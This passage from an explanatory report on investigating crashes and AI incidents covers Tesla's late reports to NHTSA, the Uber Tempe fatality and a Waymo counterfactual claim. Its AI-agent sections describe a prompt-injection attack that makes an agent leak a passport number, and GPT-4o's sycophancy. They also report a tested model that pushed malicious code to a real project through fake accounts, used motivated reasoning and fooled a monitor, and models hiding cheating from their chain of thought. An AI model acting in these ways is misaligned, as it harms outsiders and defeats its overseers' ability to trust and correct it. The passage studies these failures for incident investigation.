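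The verdict does not show how much the recovered data influenced the jury. The case shows how much private litigants may have to do when a company says it has no record. It took the plaintiffs six years and a great deal of technical skill, and people with smaller claims could not have afforded it. Tesla had no duty to report the crash under NHTSA's standing order, which came two years later.

### Tesla's late reports

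The order did apply to a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 involving a Tesla that was using the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on a software update meant to detect when glare or dust has impaired the cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. The timing suggests that Tesla neither reported the crash nor started the update until someone there looked at the crash, though it does not prove that the report prompted the update.

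Other reports were also late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into Tesla's compliance with the order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists about 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. If NHTSA found that all of these reports broke the rules, a six-week delay on each would be enough to reach the $139 million ceiling. But a report filed months after a crash is not necessarily a violation, because the deadline runs from the day Tesla had notice of the crash.

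NHTSA's questions to Tesla therefore concentrate on what the company knew and when. In the first version of its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, NHTSA said it had received allegations that Tesla was not reporting crashes that customers had told it about, and asked for a list of any such crashes. In a replacement letter dated 10 October, NHTSA dropped the request for a list and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when its own data does not corroborate them, and why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. The second version is easier to answer, but a company can describe a sound procedure without revealing how often it failed to follow it.

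Tesla sent its first answers on 21 November 2025. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", on the grounds that they would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. Some of the material identifies individual vehicles and their owners, which is a fair reason to withhold it. But if NHTSA grants the whole request, the public may learn the outcome of an inquiry into disclosure but little of the reasoning behind it.

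The query still appears to be open, with no published finding. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, mentions it among several investigations that Tesla cited when asking for more time to answer questions about Full Self-Driving.

The method of reporting may be part of the problem. Tesla learns of many crashes from data the car transmits automatically, but a violent crash can destroy the transmitter. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it said that Tesla received the data only if the car had a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. The data also came mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record.

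Those gaps hide minor crashes, which don't trigger a transmission, and some of the worst crashes, which destroy the equipment needed to send one. A company that relied on its servers alone could then report honestly and still make its cars look safer than they are. NHTSA's definition of notice guards against this by counting information from any source, so a letter from a victim's widow starts the reporting period just as a signal from the car does. In September 2025, one of the agency's questions to Tesla covered components that had failed to communicate as designed, but a footnote excluded those damaged in the crash. NHTSA may have wanted to separate faults from crash damage, and its broader questions about missing data could still reveal such cases.

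### Who holds the evidence

The second premise holds better for regulators than for anyone else. NHTSA receives thousands of crash reports every year, and most are presumably accurate. But companies write these reports, and in each of these cases the party with the most to lose from the evidence also held it. Cruise decided what to include in its narrative. Tesla had the only full copy of the snapshot and is also the main source for when it learned of its crashes.

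Some commenters on NHTSA's order proposed independent verification of the reports, including cryptographically protected records. NHTSA declined. It said that new design requirements went beyond a reporting rule, that checks would delay reports it wants while evidence is fresh, and that it can investigate reports it doubts. The objection about delay is reasonable if someone has to verify each report before the company files it, but it doesn't apply to a hash of the file, which a car could send to an outside custodian when it uploads a snapshot. In the Benavides case, such a hash would have been enough to contradict Tesla years earlier.

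Cruise's video was intact but its written account was false, so a hash would not have helped. A form with more pointed questions would be a better remedy. Sidhu and colleagues describe the choice between open text, which lets a company describe the event in its own way, and fixed categories, which are easier to compare but may not fit an unusual event. They propose a template for AI incidents, and the European Commission's draft asks for a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report. A crash form could ask whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact. Cruise would then have had to disclose the dragging or falsely answer "no", and no employee could have assumed that a video made a written answer unnecessary.

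To rely less on the company's account, some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues would let victims, journalists and other witnesses report incidents directly to an authority, although few people outside a company know enough about an AI system to say what went wrong. Courts can also count missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. If a crash destroys the car's transmitter, the most useful report may come from the police, who can note the make of the car and ask a survivor whether the automation was on. NHTSA could then ask the manufacturer about the crash and send someone to recover the computer before a scrapyard crushes the car.

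## Finding the causes of a crash: the Uber collision in Tempe

After a company hands over its records, someone must work out from them why the harm happened. This is the argument's third premise, and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of its fullest tests. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the investigators its data and, at their request, played back what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published twenty months later, traces the causes from the car's software to the state government.

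### What counts as a cause

Investigators often start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the taxi that hit Molly would have stopped in time with a clean camera, then the dirt on the camera was a cause. The test can miss causes when either of two faults would have been enough to produce the harm. If the brakes had also failed, neither cleaning the camera nor repairing the brakes alone would have saved Molly, so neither fault would count as a cause. The test can also count too many things as causes. Molly would not have been hurt if she had left home ten minutes later, but an accident report would not list her departure time as something to correct.

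A contributing factor is a condition that made a harmful event more likely or worse without being its sole cause. Investigators can therefore include poor training, for example, even when nobody can prove that better training would have prevented the crash.

A root cause is an underlying condition that someone has to change to stop the same failure from happening again. Investigators have to choose how far back to trace the causes. Suppose a car brakes late because a rule in its software makes it wait. An engineer wrote the rule because the sensors gave too many false alarms, and the company put the car on the road before fixing the sensors because it had promised investors a launch date. The engineer might call the rule the root cause, while a regulator might choose the launch date.

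The NTSB's formal finding on why an accident happened is called the probable cause, and the agency usually lists contributing factors with it. Federal law bars using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Fault trees, HFACS and Leveson's approach

A fault tree starts with the harm and works down through the failures that could produce it. Engineers join failures with "and" if the harm requires all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. The Tempe collision required both the software to fail to brake and the operator to fail to step in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses one dangerous situation in 100 and the operator misses one in 10. If the failures are independent, both happen in one situation in 1,000. But an operator who has watched the software work well for months may look away more often. If she now misses one in three, both happen in one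 in 300, and a fault tree that treats the failures as independent would still give one in 1,000, which is far too low.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, came out of research on military aviation accidents. It sorts human contributions to an accident into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision, and the organisation. For Tempe, these would include the operator's use of her phone, the monotony of watching a car drive itself, the supervisors who rarely checked on her, and the company's lack of a safety plan. The scheme makes investigators look beyond the person who made the last mistake. But anyone who searches for a failure at every level will probably find one, whether or not it affected the accident.

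Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases came up earlier, treats accidents as failures of control. Her method maps who was supposed to keep whom within safe limits, what instructions they gave, and what information they got back. On this view, an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. The Tempe crash fits this view well, since the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and held back the brakes because Uber had designed it to.

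### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The table below gives the main entries from the log, as the NTSB reconstructed it.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still |
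| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back emergency braking |
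| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The speed falls in the last rows because the software was already slowing down for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

The software predicted each object's path from its label and its earlier positions. By default, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was predicted to travel along the lane, and an "other" object to stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been tracking Herzberg across the road for three seconds, but the software treated her as a bicycle that had just appeared.

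Even if Uber's software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, so it could predict a crossing only from her observed movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that the car could no longer steer round Herzberg, and classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard was real or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator during that second.

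Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That worry was reasonable. In about 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The report does not include the number that followed sudden braking.

After the one-second delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

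The log does not show why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, and the NTSB did not try to find out. It regarded such mistakes as normal for a system under development and asked why Uber had not protected people against them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

### What would have prevented the crash

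The log is detailed enough to test several but-for claims. The following arithmetic uses the NTSB's measurements but is not the NTSB's own. The car was travelling at just under 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. If the software had braked to a stop within Uber's limits, the deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have slowed by 4.9 metres per second in that time.

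Distance while the braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.7 m

Distance at full braking: (20 − 4.9)²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m

Total: about 42 m

The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so about 48 metres remained at 2.6 seconds and about 21 metres at 1.2 seconds. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions at 2.6 seconds, predicted that she would cross, and braked at once, the car could have stopped about six metres short of her. To stop within Uber's limits, the car had to start braking by about 2.3 seconds before impact, more than a second before the software detected an emergency.

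Removing the one-second suppression alone would have made little difference. With the same limit on jerk, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph, with roughly 40% of the energy of the actual impact, and she might have survived.

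Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

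Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the system could handle pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom provided better support by driving the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

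Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was 88 metres away, and braked in time to avoid her. This is weaker evidence, because Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, and software that handles one known case can still fail with another unusual pedestrian. The simulation also tested several changes at once, so it does not show which of them mattered.

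Researchers have begun to automate the but-for test. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) describes a method that reruns a simulated crash with different obstacles to find which ones explain it. An earlier method could only remove an obstacle completely, but this one allows finer changes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) first uses 50 runs to estimate how much each obstacle mattered. This shortens the search for an explanation, although in some settings the 50 runs added more work than they saved. Methods like these could help investigators who have a good simulator and a working copy of the software. But they change what is on the road, so they would not test many of the decisions that mattered in Tempe, which Uber made in its offices.

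### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which she recorded problems with the software, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

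Another record, the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, was misleading. In it, Herzberg emerges from the dark about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights after the crash, the police put an officer with a bicycle at the same place under the same lighting, and the officer driving the car could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that the streetlights gave enough light and that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

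The operator's distraction was probably a cause under the but-for test. But the NTSB also called it a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation improves. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

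Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to take notes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with the simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to take notes, and nobody sat beside her to spot a hazard or object to her using the phone.

Uber could also have caught the phone use on video, because every car had a camera pointing at the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers used these videos to catch 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and they dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew about the problem before the crash, but its managers rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and Uber had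 given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB traced these failures to Uber's safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages risk. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager, a role the head of operations had taken on without experience in safety management. The NTSB also noted that Uber had never given the operator the drug tests its own policy required, even after the crash. This is fair evidence that Uber neglected its rules, but it does not help explain the crash, because the NTSB found that drugs had not impaired the operator.

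Arizona had not checked any of this. California required companies to apply for a permit before testing, and officials could ask for more information before granting one. Arizona required no application from a company that kept a person in the car, so Uber never had to explain to the state how it would keep its operators attentive.

The evidence for a cause generally gets weaker the further the cause is from the car. Braking distances follow from physics, and Volvo could at least simulate its own system. A second operator might have shouted a warning or might also have been watching the programme, and nobody can rerun the night to find out. It is harder still to say whether an Arizona permit would have led Uber to check its videos. But these more distant changes could prevent many crashes quite unlike this one, so they are worth investigating even when the but-for test gives no clear answer.

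### Why the NTSB put the operator first

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system, because she was distracted by her phone. It then listed contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". After these, it listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

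Critics can object that this order conflicts with the NTSB's own analysis. If people are very poor at monitoring automation, a company that relies on one unsupervised person to do it should expect that person to fail eventually, and replacing the operator would not remove the danger. This reverses Nissenbaum's barrier of blaming the computer, because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

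The NTSB does not directly explain its ranking, but its findings suggest a reason. The agency expected a system under development to make mistakes, so safety depended on the other protections around it. In an emergency, Uber's main protection was the operator, and an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which the NTSB called a clear example of deliberate distraction. Her training had also covered the ban on phones.

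These points justify calling the operator's conduct a cause, but not ranking it above Uber's. By the calculation above, software that stored Herzberg's earlier positions could also have prevented the crash, and Volvo's system probably would have. The main difference is that the operator had the last chance to act. The same evidence is at least as consistent with a finding that Uber's failure to manage a foreseeable risk was the main cause and her distraction a contributing factor.

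The list of factors is also selective. Herzberg had crossed from a wide median with a brick feature that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Of these circumstances, the probable cause mentions only her decision to cross. It also names Arizona's transport department, although the governor's executive orders had not directed the department to require applications. It omits NHTSA, even though the report criticises the agency's voluntary guidance at length and the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement with a section headed "NHTSA's Inaction".

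The order might matter less if everyone read the NTSB's findings as the explanation it intends rather than as a verdict. But newspapers can quote one sentence more easily than 78 pages, and prosecutors later charged the operator. The NTSB's six recommendations give a better idea of what it thought needed to change. They are addressed to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the association that represents state motor vehicle officials, and all of them concern how companies and governments manage the risks of testing.

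### Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica

Volvo and Uber gave their simulations to an investigator that had the log and could question both companies. In January 2026, Waymo announced the result of a counterfactual simulation to the public.

On the morning of 23 January, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car waiting in a queue and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

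Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company said the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and the company said this difference demonstrated its technology's safety benefit.

Waymo did not say which model it had used. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, links the claim to NIEON in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", is a model of an imaginary driver that Waymo also uses in its safety case. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo based the model's response times on human drivers who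 had their eyes on the road. The modellers can make the driver quicker or slower, much as if they were choosing a different percentile of the population. Once the driver responds, the braking increases at a constant rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

If the taxi and the human both brake at 7 m/s², the human would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph by starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later. This is a rough calculation that comes from neither Waymo nor the investigators. It suggests that a small change in the model's response time could noticeably change Waymo's comparison.

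Koopman mainly objects that the comparison starts too late, when the child appears, and so leaves out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down on a street full of children and stopped cars. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a competent driver might have taken a different route.

The same kind of arithmetic supports him. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6² = 253, and a car that started at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped in the same distance. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the taxi would not have touched the girl if it had been in the same place when she appeared. A human who reacted 0.3 seconds later would have had to be driving at about 12 mph or less to stop in time. Waymo may be right that its taxi did better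 than an attentive human would have at the same speed, but a human driving somewhat slower might not have hit her at all.

Waymo can reply that 17 mph was well below the legal limit and that many people drive faster past schools. Deciding what it should have to match involves standards as well as physics. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Regulators could also set the standard for comparison in advance. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses models of a "careful and competent" driver, taken from regulations, to separate avoidable simulated collisions from unavoidable ones. With an official model, the company would at least not choose the driver it had to beat. The model would still need to cover how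 fast that driver approaches a school, as well as how quickly they brake.

The NTSB has video from the taxi and from a school security camera, so it can make its own comparison. Its preliminary report, published in March 2026, does not give a cause. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she ran out. Waymo's announcement included the 14 mph figure but not the footage, response time or braking rate needed to check it.

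## Finding the causes when the failure lies in a trained model

In Tempe, the NTSB could trace the late braking to rules that Uber's engineers had written, such as the one-second delay in an emergency. The system also labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an error that no one would have written as a rule. Such labels usually come from a trained model, which calculates them from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model does well on its examples. Engineers can log every label the model produces and print out every weight without finding the reason for a mistake.

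Investigators therefore need to ask separately what triggered the failure, which component failed and which training choice contributed to it. In Molly's case, the trigger might be her dark coat against a dark hedge. The failed component might be the vision model or the software that follows objects from one image to the next. The training choice might be the developer's decision to use a dataset with few images of children at dusk. If engineers rerun the scene with a yellow coat and the car stops, they have found the trigger, but they still don't know why the model handles dark coats badly.

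### Sorting the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for analyzing incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and email accounts. Like HFACS, the framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, and divides the causes into three types.

System factors stay the same across the agent's tasks. They include the training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). Contextual factors are specific to a task and include ambiguous requests, tools with too many permissions and misleading web pages.

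Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think like people, and they regard cognitive errors as results of the other two types. An investigator who concludes only that "the agent misunderstood" has therefore described the failure without finding its cause.

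The framework matches these causes to three kinds of record.

| Record | Contents | Causes it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and what went in and out of each piece of scaffolding | All three types |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, change logs, exact version and settings, and access to the model itself | Mainly system factors; the version, settings and access also allow a rerun |
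| Tool information | Permissions, errors, stored data, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces while working towards an answer. It is one of the few records relevant to all three types of cause, although it can be misleading.

Agent logs can contain a user's private messages, so Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted extracts in incident reports and having companies keep the full logs for investigators. At the time of their paper, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having no data kept. If someone discovered a leak two months later, the log might be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an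 agent handles money or other sensitive matters.

### An agent that leaks a passport number

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI agent to compare three hotels. One hotel's web page contains instructions, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent to send the traveller's passport number to an outside address, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

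The investigators start with the activity log, which shows the hidden text entering the model shortly before the message went out. To check whether this text caused the leak, they delete it from a copy of the page and run the agent again. One run without a leak would prove little, because a model's output varies by chance. They need about 60 such runs to rule out a leak rate above one in 20, by the same 3/*n* rule that applied to taxi miles.

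The scaffolding log shows that a filter scanned the page but read only the visible text. The tool information shows that the agent could send messages to any address, although it did not need to send any to compare hotels. The model's reasoning may show what kind of error it made. If the model wrote that the hotel needed the passport number to confirm a price, it misunderstood the text. If it wrote that the request had not come from the customer and complied anyway, it made a bad decision.

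Finally, the change log shows that the developer had updated the model a week earlier. The investigators run the agent 200 times in each of five set-ups. The results below are invented.

| Set-up | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| As on the day | 70 |
| Hidden text removed | 0 |
| Filter reads hidden text | 4 |
| Agent cannot send messages | 0 |
| Previous version of the model | 12 |

Each of the four changes prevents most of the leaks, so the but-for test identifies four causes. The attacker wrote the text, someone built a filter that ignored it, the travel company gave the agent a permission it did not need, and the developer released the update. The result for the previous version is the least informative, because an update can contain many changes and the test does not show which ones mattered.

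Outsiders can rarely trace a failure to its cause within a trained model. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to block the email's instructions, but they would have needed the logs and the model's reasoning to tell whether the model had misclassified the instructions as a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

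### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users. The main question was what had changed in training, because OpenAI did not need to look for an unusual input or a broken tool. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. In a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

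OpenAI could only say "may", even though it had the data, the weights and the staff who had made the changes. User feedback is a plausible cause, since people often reward answers that agree with them, but that tendency does not establish how much the feedback contributed here.

Engineers usually test such suspicions by ablation, which means removing one element and testing again. Suppose a model flatters people only if changes A and B are both present. Adding either change alone to the old model causes no flattery, which would explain how each could look beneficial by itself. Removing either one from the new model stops the flattery, so ablation works. But if either change alone is enough to cause flattery, the flattery continues when only one is removed. Ablation then has the same weakness as the but-for test, and the engineers might wrongly clear both changes.

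Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but three changes require 2³ = 8 versions and ten require 1,024. Each version may need its own training run. Developers can save money by experimenting on small models, if they are willing to assume a large model would respond the same way.

A cause is much easier to find when it is something a person wrote. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. A change log can show who edited a prompt and when, and engineers can restore the old wording to see whether the behaviour stops.

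### Replaying an attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to explain a more serious failure. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

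In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The report quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

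During the run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Perhaps it simply believed, wrongly, that they were. At the Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code. They added between 0 and 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to its actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. They also asked the model, starting from the same summaries,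 whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

These samples are small but informative. A result of 25 out of 25 implies, with 95% confidence, that the model would continue at least 89% of the time. A result of 3 out of 25 is compatible with a rate of about 3% to 31%. Missing information about the maintainer was therefore probably not a but-for cause at that stage of the task, whereas an explicit prohibition usually made a difference.

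The replays do not show what the model would have done if it had known the facts from the beginning, because each one started after it had planned the attack. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four other incidents from its own testing and found that when a model receives information can matter. In one incident, Mythos 5 had published malicious software on the real internet. Anthropic replayed parts of that run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Its own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

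The Institute's replays differed from the original run in other ways. The researchers replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones, and used Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to run the simulator and classify the results.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5.1's low rate might mean that Anthropic had corrected the fault, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and may have behaved well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree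 about which explanation is right.

### What a model writes about its own reasons

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. The most common was that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the conclusion allowed the model to continue its task.

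Anthropic took its models' written reasoning too literally. In July 2026 it described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real, but it hardly ever did so during the incident. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly done so for only 1%.

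The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. In a later test, the model claimed in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour in logs, accepted this claim and did not flag the incident.

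Written reasoning can still provide good leads. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a programming test. The same research found that penalising a model for writing such thoughts can teach it to hide them and cheat anyway. Investigators should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning, since this affects how reliable the reasoning is as evidence. They should also check the reasoning against evidence other than the model's own account, as both sets of replays did.

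### Tracing behaviour back to training

Data attribution tries to measure how much a particular training example contributed to what a model does. In principle, the influence of an example *z* is a difference between two models:

influence of *z* = behaviour after training on all the data − behaviour after training on all the data except *z*

If the vision model misses 30% of children in low light, and would miss 29% without one batch of mislabelled images, that batch accounts for one percentage point. Nobody can retrain a large model once for each of its millions of training examples, so researchers use approximations. Influence functions, one family of these, use the finished model to estimate how its weights would shift if an example counted slightly less in training.

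Even an exact calculation could miss the cause. If the data contains a thousand near-copies of a bad example, removing one changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. Outsiders also need the training data, which developers often keep secret. The method suits reinforcement learning less well because the model learns from its own attempts, so there may be no original document to trace the failure to.

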